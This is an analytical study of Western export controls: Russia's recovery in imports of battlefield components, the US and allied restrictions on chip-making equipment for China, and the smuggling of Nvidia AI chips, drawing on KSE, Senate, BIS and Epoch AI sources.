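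The table shows the groups, or tiers, on the list and where Russia turned for each. It draws on two issues of *Russian CHP Imports Tracker*, a quarterly study by the KSE Institute at the Kyiv School of Economics, published in April (Risinger, Talalaievskyi and Hilgenstock, 2026) and July (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026).

| Tier | Goods | Where Russia turned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Integrated circuits (chips) | Hong Kong and mainland China |
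| 2 | Wireless, satellite-navigation and simple electronic parts | Mainly China; some network equipment probably through Kazakhstan |
| 3.A | Other electronic components, navigation equipment, cameras | Mainly China; India for a few months in 2024 |
| 3.B | Bearings, optical and other mechanical parts | Malaysia, Kazakhstan and Thailand, as well as China |
| 4.A | Equipment for making and testing electronics | Mainly China |
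| 4.B | Computer-controlled machine tools | China |

### The fall and the recovery

Russia stopped publishing detailed trade statistics in 2022, so economists have to reconstruct its imports. They can add up what other countries report selling to Russia, or use records of individual shipments into Russia, which circulate unofficially but become patchier after 2023.

*Challenges of Export Controls Enforcement* (Bilousova, Hilgenstock and colleagues, 2024) uses shipment records to measure Russia's imports. Before the sanctions, Russia imported $1.04 billion of battlefield goods a month. The average fell to $565 million in the next six months but returned to roughly its old level within another six. From January to October 2023 it was $932 million, about 10% below the level before the sanctions. Imports of other components that the weapons industry uses were down by about 29%.

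These figures give a rough value for *r*, the fraction of a lost supply that a buyer can replace. If the coalition supplied half of Russia's prewar imports of these goods, the 45% fall means that Russia at first replaced only about a tenth of what the coalition withheld. By 2023, on the same assumption, it was replacing about 80%, the value used earlier for a single country with strong rivals. But these figures are in dollars, and Russia was paying more for many goods. If prices had risen by 40%, $932 million would have bought what $666 million bought before the war, and Russia would still have been short by more than a third.

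*Using the financial system to enforce export controls* (Hilgenstock, Ribakova and colleagues, 2024) describes how most of the recovery came through mainland China, Hong Kong, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Imports through Armenia, Georgia, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan also surged. Chip shipments from China to Russia reportedly rose from $51 million in 2021 to $570 million in 2022.

*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, shows the same pattern in export data obtained from AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, four American companies whose chips turn up most often in Russian weapons. Between 2021 and 2023 the number of chips they exported to Kazakhstan rose more than 550-fold, to Armenia almost 12-fold and to Turkey 2.4-fold. Kazakhstan's increase is so large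 partly because the country had bought very few chips before. The companies' exports to China and Hong Kong fell, but they were so large that diverting enough chips to supply Russia's missile factories would not have shown up in the totals.

### What the official statistics missed

In the first two issues of its tracker, the KSE Institute relied on data from Russia's trading partners. The countries with usable data account for about 97% of Russia's imports, but the United Arab Emirates is not among them. According to these data, Russia's imports of the listed goods fell by more than half and did not return to their pre-war level. China's share rose from 25–30% before the war to about 75%.

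The third issue, in October 2026, was much less encouraging. KSE's *Official trade statistics may not fully reflect the true volume* (2026) compares the official statistics with shipment records and reports that imports in 2023 may have matched or exceeded pre-war levels before declining in 2024. Hong Kong's recorded exports of listed goods to Russia had more than halved since the invasion, but the true amount may have doubled. The estimated gap between official and actual trade was $5–6 billion for Hong Kong and $6–7 billion for China. China's estimated share was lower, at 50–70%, because Hong Kong's was higher.

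The October estimate is more believable for 2023, since Hong Kong traders who fear American sanctions have good reason not to declare Russia as the destination. The decline in 2024 is less certain because the later records have gaps. Chips, the coalition's highest priority, were the only group whose estimated imports stayed above pre-war levels, although higher prices may account for part of the excess.

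The United States had more success when it threatened banks. In December 2023 Biden authorised sanctions on foreign banks that handled payments for Russia's arms industry. Russia's imports of Tier 3.A goods from India were $1–10 million a month in 2023 but reached $69 million in June 2024. In July the deputy treasury secretary, Wally Adeyemo, reportedly wrote to warn India's banking association. Imports rose to $137 million in August, then fell to $7 million in September. Risinger and colleagues treat the fall as a sign of the threat's power, though they think Russian and Indian efforts to balance their trade also played a part. AI servers reportedly reached Russia through an Indian firm as well. Malaysia's sales of Tier 3.B goods also fell, from $20 million in August 2024 to less than $1 million a month for most of 2025. But Thailand's exports of listed goods reached a record $32 million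 in February 2025, the last month for which it had reported.

### What Russia paid

Risinger and Hilgenstock also tried to measure how much extra Russia paid. For each type of goods, they compared the price per item that China charged Russia with the price it charged everyone else, month by month until August 2025. Russia was already paying more than other customers in 2021. The premium doubled in 2023, when Chinese sales rose sharply, and reached about 300% in 2025, so Russia was paying about four times as much as China's other customers.

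Across all its suppliers, Russia paid a premium of less than 50% over the world price for most of the war, and the premium has recently declined. The two results can both be right because Chinese goods are often cheap. If a Chinese factory sells a part to Russia for $4 and to other customers for $1, while the world average is $3, Russia pays 300% more than the factory's other customers but 33% more than the world price. Russia also bought some electronics from other countries at or below the world price.

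The price data cannot show that the controls caused the premium, and the authors do not claim they did. A single customs code covers both cheap and expensive versions of a product, so a higher average price may mean that Russia was buying better goods. The premium is clearest for machine tools, which Russia had bought mostly from coalition countries. The premium on Chinese machine tools was modest before the war and close to 300% by 2025. Yet machine tools are also the only product group whose imports to Russia have risen since the controls began, according to the official statistics, so Russia's arms factories evidently wanted them badly enough to pay the higher prices.

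A high price hardly matters for chips in missiles, because paying four times as much for a $20 chip adds $60 to the cost of the missile. Price is more of a burden for goods that Russia needs in bulk or that are expensive individually.

### Tracing parts from recovered weapons

Ukraine has given investigators a steady supply of finished weapons, which they rarely had in earlier cases. In August 2022 the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, listed 450 foreign components from Russian weapons, 318 of them American. By August 2026 Ukraine had counted 5,816 foreign parts in 202 types of weapon and equipment, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine uncovers thousands of Western-made parts hidden inside Russian missiles and drones*. The totals grow as investigators take more weapons apart, so they do not measure how much Russia imports.

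The most useful investigations start with a single part recovered from a weapon. Conflict Armament Research, an organisation that documents weapons in war zones, examines wreckage with the Ukrainian military and records each component's maker, model number and other markings. It then asks the manufacturer when the part was made, which distributor received it and who the intended customer was. Investigators can trace the sales from there to the company that sent the part to Russia. The US government has added new companies to the Entity List as a result of this work.

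A chip's date of manufacture is particularly useful evidence, because a date after the invasion rules out the explanation that Russia is only using up old stock. Damien Spleeters of Conflict Armament Research told the Senate subcommittee in February 2024 that a growing share of the American chips in Russian weapons were made after the invasion. *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (YAC News, November 2026) reported chips dated March 2026 in a drone shot down near Kyiv. If the report is right, the chips went from an American company to a Russian weapon over Ukraine in less than nine months.

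Tracing depends on manufacturers' answers, which were often slow. AMD took three or four months and usually supplied the details. Intel took six months or longer for more than two-thirds of its replies, and once only referred the investigators to the list of distributors on its website. Texas Instruments had received more than 100 requests since August 2022 but had apparently sent no findings by July 2024. By March 2024, Analog Devices had not engaged with any of the 20 requests it received, and it did not contact the investigators until that July.

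No comparable evidence exists for AI chips in Chinese data centres. Anyone who finds the wreckage of a Russian missile in Ukraine can read the markings on its chips, but a data centre's chips stay in a building whose owner controls who enters. The trained models and answers that leave the building don't carry the serial numbers of the chips that produced them. Investigators of chip smuggling to China therefore have to trace chips forward from the sale, using invoices, shipping records and informants, and they may never find out where the chips ended up.

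### The Senate investigators on enforcement

The subcommittee's staff argued that the chipmakers had done too little. In early 2024 BIS gave the four companies customs data to check against their sales records, and each found customers that might be passing goods to Russia. Similar data had already been on sale. AMD later found 11 more suspicious firms by running a special report in software that anyone could buy. Texas Instruments did not ask people who bought chips on its website to name the final user. Buyers only had to tick a box confirming that they were not military users or that the chips were not for military use.

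In December 2024 the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations published a second staff report under the same title, on BIS. The agency's inflation-adjusted budget for core export control work had hardly changed since 2010, while its licensing workload had doubled between 2012 and 2023. It had 11 export control officers abroad, fewer than half as many as in mid-2026. They and visiting teams made 1,304 checks related to Russia in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, including five in Armenia and none in Georgia. Russia recorded more than 800,000 imports of high-priority goods in the first ten months of 2023 alone.

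The agency's main computer systems dated from 2006. Staff could search for only one company at a time, and a search for "Inc." could miss a company filed under "Incorporated". Officials estimated that a proper replacement would cost $100 million.

Money was only part of the problem. The legal definition of "knowledge" includes awareness that a violation is highly probable, which would cover a seller who ignores obvious warning signs, but BIS had never brought a case on that basis. It had reviewed the compliance plans of only four semiconductor companies between fiscal year 2022 and May 2024. In January 2024 its head of enforcement said that much larger fines were coming, but 11 months later it had announced none. BIS has since imposed some much larger fines over exports to China, but its fines over exports to Russia have stayed small. YAC News reports that the Commerce Department fined six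 firms a total of $5.6 million over exports to Russia between January 2025 and November 2026, an average of less than $1 million each.

The staff called the controls on Russia "ineffective" largely because imports had recovered by the end of 2023. That judgement doesn't account for the higher prices or any later decline in imports. But the findings on the agency's staffing and computers are better supported, because they rest on the agency's own figures and a demonstration of the systems.

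### Did coordination fail?

Almost every important Western supplier joined the coalition, but Russia could still make more than 200 ballistic and cruise missiles a month in late 2026, according to Ukrainian sources cited in h.ua's *Росія повернулася до американських мікрочипів у виробництві ракет* (2026). This could mean that coordination failed. A more favourable reading is that the coalition did what it could, raising Russia's costs and forcing it to accept worse goods, while non-members limited the effect.

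There is fairly good evidence that the controls raised Russia's costs, but less evidence that they lowered the quality of its imports. By June 2026 about 67% of Russia's listed imports came from producers based outside the coalition, up from 55% in 2023, according to slides titled *Russian Sanctions Circumvention* (2026). Russia has switched to other manufacturers to some extent, but nobody has measured how much worse the substitutes are. Russia seems to have avoided substitutes in its missiles. According to h.ua, its missile manufacturers tried Russian chips in 2025, found them inadequate and went back to American ones in 2026. Ukrainian officials have an interest in saying this because they want stricter controls on American chips, but the parts they recover support the claim. If the account is true, coalition companies still make chips that Russia cannot replace, and the coalition has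 not managed to withhold them.

The more favourable reading fits most of the list better. Members stopped selling directly, which CoCom's members did not always do, and the trade moved to places where their laws had little force. For chips, however, the coalition is partly to blame. bne IntelliNews' *Russia imports a third of battlefield technology from Western companies* reports that almost half of the listed goods Russia imported in the first ten months of 2023 were made for companies based in coalition countries. Even without Beijing's help, those governments could have required their companies to audit distributors and answer tracing requests.

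The coalition therefore found it much easier to agree on a list than to enforce it with equal effort. The National Academies panel had asked for both in 1987. A wider coalition would help most if it included China, and the economists Deryugina and Shepotylo argue in *China's Support for Russia* (2026) that Europe could press China to cooperate. The EU bought about $560 billion of Chinese goods in 2025. They propose offering China better access to European markets if it verifiably ends its support for Russia's military, and penalizing it if it does not, though they accept that China might retaliate. The coalition may also have some leverage over machine tools, because the Chinese machines in Russian missile factories contain European, Japanese and Taiwanese control systems, motors and spindles. China's machine makers could lose access to those parts if the coalition made sales conditional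 on where the finished machines went, but the coalition would then have to track the machines as well as the parts.

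## Chip-making machines and allied governments, 2018–2026

Russia could replace many Western goods with similar ones from China and elsewhere, but the machines that make advanced chips come mostly from a few firms in the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. If all three governments blocked sales to a buyer, it would have almost no other suppliers. The United States has used this advantage against China since about 2018, but it has repeatedly disagreed with the other two governments about how much to restrict.

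### A few firms in three countries

A chip factory builds circuits in layers on a disc of silicon called a wafer. For each layer, one machine lays down a thin film, a lithography machine projects a pattern onto it with light, and a third machine etches away the parts the pattern leaves exposed. Other machines inspect the wafer for faults or fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts electricity. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* lists the leading makers of these machines as ASML in the Netherlands, Tokyo Electron in Japan, and Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States.

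Lithography is the hardest step to copy. Most machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and ASML shares that market with the Japanese firms Nikon and Canon. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, whose wavelength is about 14 times shorter, and only ASML sells machines that use it. EUV machines took decades to develop, and so few chipmakers can afford them that a second supplier would have struggled to recover its costs.

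These machines are also easier to police than almost anything else in the AI stack, because a smuggler could not easily supply the engineers and spare parts needed to keep one running.

### From Huawei to the whole of China

The first important refusal came from the Netherlands. In 2018 the Dutch government gave ASML a licence to ship an EUV machine to a Chinese customer, but after American lobbying it let the licence lapse before ASML had delivered the machine. ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China (Stanciuc 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*).

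The United States put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. This did little to stop Huawei from getting chips, because TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, was producing Huawei's designs in Taiwan with too little American content to need a licence. In May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment or software. Three months later BIS extended the rule to nearly all other chips bound for Huawei. TSMC could not run its factories without American machines, so it stopped supplying Huawei. In December 2020 BIS added SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, to the Entity List.

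In October 2022 the United States extended its controls from particular companies to all of China, restricting advanced AI chips, the machines for making them, and the components China would need to build such machines itself. The rule also required a licence for almost any American item going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips, defined as processors of the 16-nanometre generation or newer and the denser kinds of memory. (A smaller number means a newer generation, though it no longer measures any part of the chip.) The restrictions on help from American engineers date from the same rule.

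Less than a year later Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a 7-nanometre processor made by SMIC. SMIC had no EUV machines, so it used DUV machines to print each fine pattern in several passes. TSMC had used this method, called multi-patterning, for its own early 7-nanometre chips.

Multi-patterning is slower and wastes more chips. Suppose a chip has ten finely patterned layers and each exposure ruins 1% of the chips. With one exposure per layer, about 90% survive. With four, about 67% survive, and those layers take four times as long on the lithography machines. A factory that relies on this method therefore needs many more DUV machines, so the stock of older machines in China was important.

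BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 and again on 2 December 2024. Until the second revision, American toolmakers could build a machine in a foreign factory and sell it to an advanced Chinese plant, provided that no American took part. The revision added a new version of the foreign direct product rule that covered foreign-made equipment, including any that contained even one chip made with American tools, as in practice all chips are. BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which by then had their own controls. It did not exempt South Korea, though CSIS notes that it could do so later if Seoul adopted equivalent rules.

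### The Dutch and Japanese rules

American officials knew in 2022 that the United States could not keep chip-making machines from China by itself. One conceded at the time that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

The Netherlands and Japan had the legal means to join the US controls. EU law lets a member state control exports of goods that are not on the EU list for reasons of public security, and the Dutch government used that power in June 2023 to require licences for advanced chip-making equipment. Japan added 23 types of equipment to its control list under a 1949 trade law.

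But the allied rules were narrower than the American ones. Kevin Wolf, the former Commerce Department official who had proposed a successor to CoCom, described three gaps to a Senate committee in February 2023. Dutch and Japanese citizens could still help China's advanced factories, neither country would restrict sales to named Chinese chip companies, and neither had a control aimed at China's own makers of chip-making machines. Japan also did not presume that it would deny licence applications, so its exporters had a better chance of getting a licence than their American competitors did.

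Firms can also easily and legally get round a control that covers a list of goods but does not restrict who makes them abroad. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for certain chip-making chemicals bound for South Korea. Japanese firms moved production to their subsidiaries in South Korea, according to a World Bank analysis cited by CSIS. The later Dutch and Japanese rules on machines are equivalent to the American ones for only some of the listed equipment, although *Where the Chips Fall* describes them as equivalent overall.

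Japan and the Netherlands also acted late, announcing their plans in March 2023, five months after the American rule. Japan's rules took effect in July and the Dutch ones in September, so Chinese companies had most of a year to buy machines they expected to lose access to. Chinese imports of chip-making equipment rose from $2.9 billion in June and July 2022 to $5 billion in the same months of 2023, according to a Financial Times analysis of customs data. Most of the imports came from the Netherlands and Japan.

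Some of that 72% increase would have happened anyway, since Chinese firms were also building factories for older, unrestricted chips. But the same DUV machines last for many years and can also make restricted chips. By the time the Dutch government extended its licensing to two older DUV models in September 2024, American rules had covered those models for almost a year and many Chinese factories already had them.

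### Servicing, spare parts and foreign plants in China

Chip-making machines still depend on their makers after delivery, because engineers must constantly recalibrate them and replace worn parts, such as the lasers that provide a DUV machine's light. American companies need a licence to do this work in China's advanced factories. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, a June 2026 analysis, ASML and Tokyo Electron can service machines there without one, even machines they could no longer sell. Servicing can bring in as much as a quarter of a toolmaker's income, so the American firms resent losing it to competitors.

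Some experts think the machines would stop working within a year if servicing ended. ChinaTalk doubts this, because the engineers whom ASML and Tokyo Electron employ in China are mostly Chinese and could go to work for the factories directly. Spare parts would be harder to replace, so a ban on them would probably do more damage than a ban on visits by engineers. ASML's subsidiary Cymer and Japan's Gigaphoton supply the lasers, though China's RSLaser might be able to take over. Unauthorised dealers also sell copied parts. Nobody has tested how long an advanced Chinese factory could run on these substitutes.

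Officials must also determine which factories are advanced. SMIC had one plant for advanced chips and another for older ones, and an overhead track carried wafers between them. A supplier could lawfully send a machine to the plant for older chips, where it could process wafers from the advanced plant. Since December 2024, BIS has told exporters to treat such a connection as a warning sign.

Foreign companies' factories in China were a separate problem. Samsung and SK Hynix, the South Korean memory makers, produce a large share of their chips there, and TSMC has a plant in Nanjing. Applying the 2022 rules strictly would have hurt allies as well as China, so BIS gave the three companies one-year permissions to keep importing equipment, and later made those permissions open-ended. In 2025 it replaced them with annual approvals for 2026. Annual approvals let officials check what each plant plans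 to install, and they give Washington leverage over South Korean and Taiwanese companies in other negotiations.

### The Applied Materials penalty

The largest enforcement case over these machines involved an American company, Applied Materials, which sold 180 machines worth about $1.4 billion to SMIC between 2016 and 2020. In spring 2020 the company's trade staff began to expect restrictions and discussed moving part of the assembly of its ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon, from Massachusetts to South Korea.

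According to BIS's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea*, BIS told the company on 25 September 2020 that it needed a licence to send SMIC this kind of equipment. The next day a manager told employees to "go into hyper drive" on Korea. The company shipped half-built implanters and all the remaining parts to its Korean subsidiary, which finished and tested the machines and sent them to SMIC. It did this 54 times between March 2021 and June 2022. The equipment in these shipments and two attempted ones was worth about $126 million.

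Applied Materials applied to BIS for more than 100 licences for SMIC over the same period, including some to ship implanters directly. But it worried that waiting for answers would put $1 billion of business a year at risk, according to Kharon, a company that researches sanctions and trade risks. Applied Materials' trade staff had concluded that a machine "substantially transformed" in Korea was no longer American. Customs law uses that test to decide where a product was made, but the export regulations do not include it.

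In February 2026 BIS (2026) announced a penalty of about $252 million, the second-largest in its history. This was twice the value of the goods and the most the law allowed. The staff and senior executives responsible for the shipments no longer work for the company. But the penalty came almost five years after the first shipment, and SMIC had been able to use the machines throughout. The penalty was also less than 1% of the company's $25.8 billion revenue in fiscal year 2022, and equalled about three months of the revenue (not profit) the company had feared losing.

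BIS could enforce the controls relatively easily in this case because the company was American, had written down its plans in internal emails, and could pay a penalty. BIS would have had none of these advantages against a front company.

### Smaller cases involving SMIC

In January 2026 the German engineering company Exyte agreed to pay $1.5 million because its Chinese subsidiary had helped transfer more than 800 items to SMIC's Beijing operation during construction of a chip factory. Edwards (2026) explains in *BIS's 2026 Enforcement Agenda Takes Shape* that the goods, worth about $2.85 million, were ordinary parts such as flowmeters and pressure transmitters. They needed a licence only because SMIC was on the Entity List. The sales took place inside China, so customs officers could not have stopped them. Exyte reported itself, which helped it avoid a maximum penalty of more than $5 million.

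Exyte's subsidiary did not realise that American law applied to a sale between two companies in China. Coastal PVA Technology, a Californian maker of wafer-cleaning brushes, had no written export policy and did not know that it needed a licence to sell them to SMIC. Such firms may learn the rules from the penalties, but finding the end user is becoming harder. A lawyer interviewed by Kharon said that Chinese distributors used to give exporters their customers' full names, but may be less willing to now that Beijing has told them to ignore some American sanctions.

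### TSMC's chips for Huawei

The most damaging known leak went through TSMC, which had good reason to obey American rules. In October 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian company that takes chips apart, found silicon from TSMC in Huawei's Ascend 910B AI processor. Suspicion fell on Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered a very similar chip from TSMC. Sophgo denied doing any business with Huawei. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo and told the American government what had happened. BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025.

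A 2025 estimate put the number of pieces of silicon at more than two million. Huawei's next processor, the 910C, combines two of them, so that was enough for about a million chips. Through one deception, Huawei had obtained a larger quantity of advanced silicon than SMIC could probably have supplied in a year or more.

TSMC had the design files and made the chips itself, but did not know who they were for. It is hard to say how much it should have suspected. A large AI processor from a little-known designer was an unusual order, and TSMC could have compared the design with Huawei's existing chip. In April 2025 Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more as a result of an American investigation.

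BIS responded in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule. Foundries are factories that make chips to other companies' designs. The rule presumes that any processor of the 16-nanometre generation or better is a restricted AI chip. A foundry can overcome this presumption if BIS trusts the designer, or if the foundry or an approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. Companies can count transistors much more reliably than they can judge a customer's honesty. Because the rule relies on checking the chip, investigators no longer need to prove what the foundry suspected about the buyer.

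### What China can make

SMIC has kept advancing without EUV machines. In late 2025 TechInsights found that a new Huawei phone used a SMIC process more advanced than its 7-nanometre one but less advanced than TSMC's 5-nanometre process from 2020. Large AI processors are harder to make than phone chips because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a fault. According to press reports in early 2025, the yield (the share of chips that work) for Huawei's 910C was about 40%, double that of a year earlier.

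Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Private analysts' estimates were several times higher, partly because they counted chips containing TSMC's silicon. Kessler's estimate may have been low because he was defending the controls, but the gap also shows how much of Huawei's apparent production depended on the Sophgo orders.

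By then memory was becoming as serious a limit as processors. An AI chip spends much of its time waiting for data, so its makers surround the processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which stacks layers of memory chips and connects them vertically. In 2023 SK Hynix, Samsung and the American company Micron supplied the whole market. Huawei's best processors used Samsung's HBM, and the December 2024 rule stopped new sales to China. CSIS suggested that controlling HBM could work better than controlling processors, since so few firms can make it. But Huawei had stockpiled a lot of HBM before the rule, and the research firm SemiAnalysis expected the shortage to constrain the company only once the stockpile ran out, around the end of 2025. CXMT, China's largest maker of the kind of memory chip used in HBM, was developing its own HBM.

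China is also trying to build its own lithography machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, which included former ASML engineers, had built a prototype that produced EUV light but had not yet made working chips. The government's target for usable chips was 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. ASML took many years to go from its first prototype to machines reliable enough for factories, though a team that knows which designs worked can avoid many of ASML's mistakes.

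### Slowed or sped up?

People who think the controls worked point out that SMIC has to make advanced chips by a slow and wasteful method. With EUV machines and unlimited servicing, it would presumably have made more chips, more cheaply. Even its 7-nanometre chips depended on foreign DUV machines, many of which it could buy only because the allied rules came late.

ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that further limits would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. ASML would lose a lot of money from such limits, but his argument has some support. Before the controls, Chinese factories had little reason to risk their production on unproven local machines when they could buy the world's best. Now local toolmakers have customers who will tolerate early faults and help correct them. Chinese etching and deposition machines are already at or near the standard that advanced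 chips require, according to ChinaTalk.

But China was already subsidising its chip industry heavily before 2018 and would probably have continued. *Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment* (2026), from the office of Congressman Michael Baumgartner, compares these subsidies with those that made China dominant in solar panels. On this view, China would have replaced foreign machines eventually, and selling it more of them would only have helped its chipmakers in the meantime.

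The controls can both delay China and move sales to Chinese toolmakers, and the balance differs by machine. They have probably delayed China by several years in lithography, where it had no substitute close to ready. In etching and deposition, they may mostly have moved sales from American and Japanese firms to Chinese ones. This is a reason to restrict a short list centred on lithography, its parts and HBM rather than ban every tool in the factory.

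### The MATCH Act

In April 2026, members of both chambers of Congress proposed the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act to make allies' rules as strict as the American ones. As introduced, the bill would ban sales of DUV lithography systems to all of China, restrict five Chinese chip companies by name, and prohibit servicing at advanced factories. If allies did not adopt equivalent rules within 150 days, the Commerce Department would have to apply the foreign direct product rule to their companies. The bill would also write existing controls into law, so that no president could trade them away without Congress.

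On 8 December 2026 a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defence bill, which included a version of the MATCH Act. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said this version was softer than the original (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). It would still ban the use of American technology in several important tools that companies may currently sell to China. The House could vote within days.

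The Dutch government calls the bill's reach over foreign firms "unacceptable between partners". Its trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, was due in Washington that week to lobby against it, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). The European Commission supports the Dutch and is considering countermeasures, according to The Hague Insider's *Netherlands wins EU backing against US MATCH Act as Brussels weighs retaliation* (2026). IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at risk. China provided nearly a third of the company's revenue in 2025, according to Stanciuc, though IO+ gives about one-fifth.

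The dispute resembles the pipeline quarrel of 1982, when European governments ordered their firms to ignore an American ban. According to ChinaTalk, the allies will protest less this time, because Washington has negotiated with them for years and only the profits of particular companies are at stake. Washington's position is also stronger, since ASML's machines depend on American parts that the company could not quickly replace. But cutting ASML off would also stop the machines that TSMC and Intel need to make chips for American customers. In 1982 the Commerce Department narrowed its denial orders for a similar reason. The threat of a cutoff may be enough to get a compromise on servicing and parts, but Washington could hardly carry it out in full without hurting American chip buyers.

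### China's answer: minerals

China has used its own chokepoints to respond to several of these rules. In July 2023, days after the Dutch government published its equipment controls, Beijing announced licensing for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in electronics and optics. It banned their export to the United States on 3 December 2024, the day after BIS issued its new rules. In October 2025 it claimed the right to license foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, much as the United States does with American technology. The two governments agreed to a truce at the end of that month, and in November China suspended its October rules and the United States suspended its rule on companies owned by listed firms.

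Beijing has also denounced the MATCH Act and related bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026). ChinaTalk suggests that China might retaliate less against Congress than against a president, who can bargain over a rule and withdraw it. But China might also retaliate more, because if a president cannot withdraw the controls, it may see less reason to refrain from restricting mineral exports in the hope of a deal. The Netherlands and Japan could also face retaliation, although neither would have chosen the policy that provoked it.

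## Smuggled AI chips and the agency that pursues them, 2022–2026

A finished AI chip is far easier to smuggle than the machines that make it. It fits in one hand, sells for tens of thousands of dollars and runs without visits from its maker's engineers. Traders have kept supplying the best chips to buyers in China despite the American controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the most detailed study of the trade, estimates that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The margin of error is wide, and the share could have been a fifth or more than half.

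### Chips built to fit the rules

The October 2022 rule restricted a chip only if it crossed two limits. The first was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992. The second limit was 600 gigabytes a second for exchanging data with other chips. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips at once, and slow links leave chips idle until data arrives from the others.

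Nvidia needed to change only one of the two numbers, and within about a month it was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its links slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. It later slowed the links of the more powerful H100 in the same way to make the H800. Chinese engineers made up for some of the lost speed with better software. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, which it published in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

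In October 2023 BIS dropped the link-speed test and began to measure performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimetres. Without this measure, a designer could have split one powerful chip into several small ones, each below the TPP limit. The new rule restricted every chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and less powerful ones if their performance density was high enough. A chip with a TPP between 1,600 and 2,400 was not restricted if its density was below 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9.

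| Nvidia chip | TPP | Link speed (GB per second) | Status for buyers in China before January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted from October 2022 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | No licence needed until April 2025 |
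| H200 | about 15,800 | 900 | Restricted |
| B200 | about 36,000 | 1,800 | Restricted |

The H20 does only about 15% as many operations a second as an H100, but its memory is faster. A chip running a model for users spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so the H20 was better at this work than one would expect from its TPP. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chip designers that if they redesigned a chip to get under the limits, she would control it the next day, but the government took 16 months to control the H20. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth, which Epoch AI counts as equal to 220,000 H100s. The US lifted the restriction in July 2025, but China then restricted imports of the chip.

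Chinese companies had little reason to pay smugglers while they could buy A800s and H800s legally. In late 2023 the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, judged that smuggling was still fairly small but expected it to grow. It did, and the tighter rules of October 2023 and April 2025 gave buyers more reason to turn to smugglers.

### From the designer to the data centre

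Nvidia designs its chips in California, but TSMC makes most of them in Taiwan, and much of their memory comes from South Korea. Server makers such as Super Micro, Dell and several Taiwanese companies then put eight or more chips in each server. They sell the servers to cloud companies or to distributors, the distributors sell to resellers, and eventually somebody installs the servers in a data centre. A chip can go through all these steps without entering the United States. The company that pays may be in a different country from the servers. In its fiscal year 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its revenue to customers in Singapore, but goods shipped there made up less than 2% of revenue.

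Each seller usually knows only its own customer. Investigators can demand records from Nvidia, Dell or Super Micro, but they need the Malaysian authorities' help to get them from a reseller in Malaysia.

Court records describe two broad patterns. In the smaller cases, traders inside the United States bought chips and sent them abroad under false descriptions. In the larger ones, a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers openly, declared that it would use them itself, and passed them on to buyers in China.

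Selling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers there advertise. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported more than 70 distributors offering restricted chips online, and a month later the New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to stock them. One dealer described a single order of 2,000 chips. The final sale is therefore the easiest to observe, but American officials have no power over the dealers.

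### Operation Gatekeeper and the Singapore fraud case

In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people over the export of 400 A100s, partly through a company registered as a property business. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, which involved much larger sums. Alan Hao Hsu, a Texan, and his company Hao Global had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling and unlawful exports. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. More than $50 million of the money came from China. Agents seized over $50 million in chips and cash, and prosecutors charged two other businessmen, one in New York and one in Virginia.

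Epoch AI, citing the plea agreement, reports that 1,776 of the chips reached China. At around $30,000 each, these would have cost a little over $50 million, so much of the $160 million was probably for failed shipments. On the day the department announced the case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell H200s to approved customers in China.

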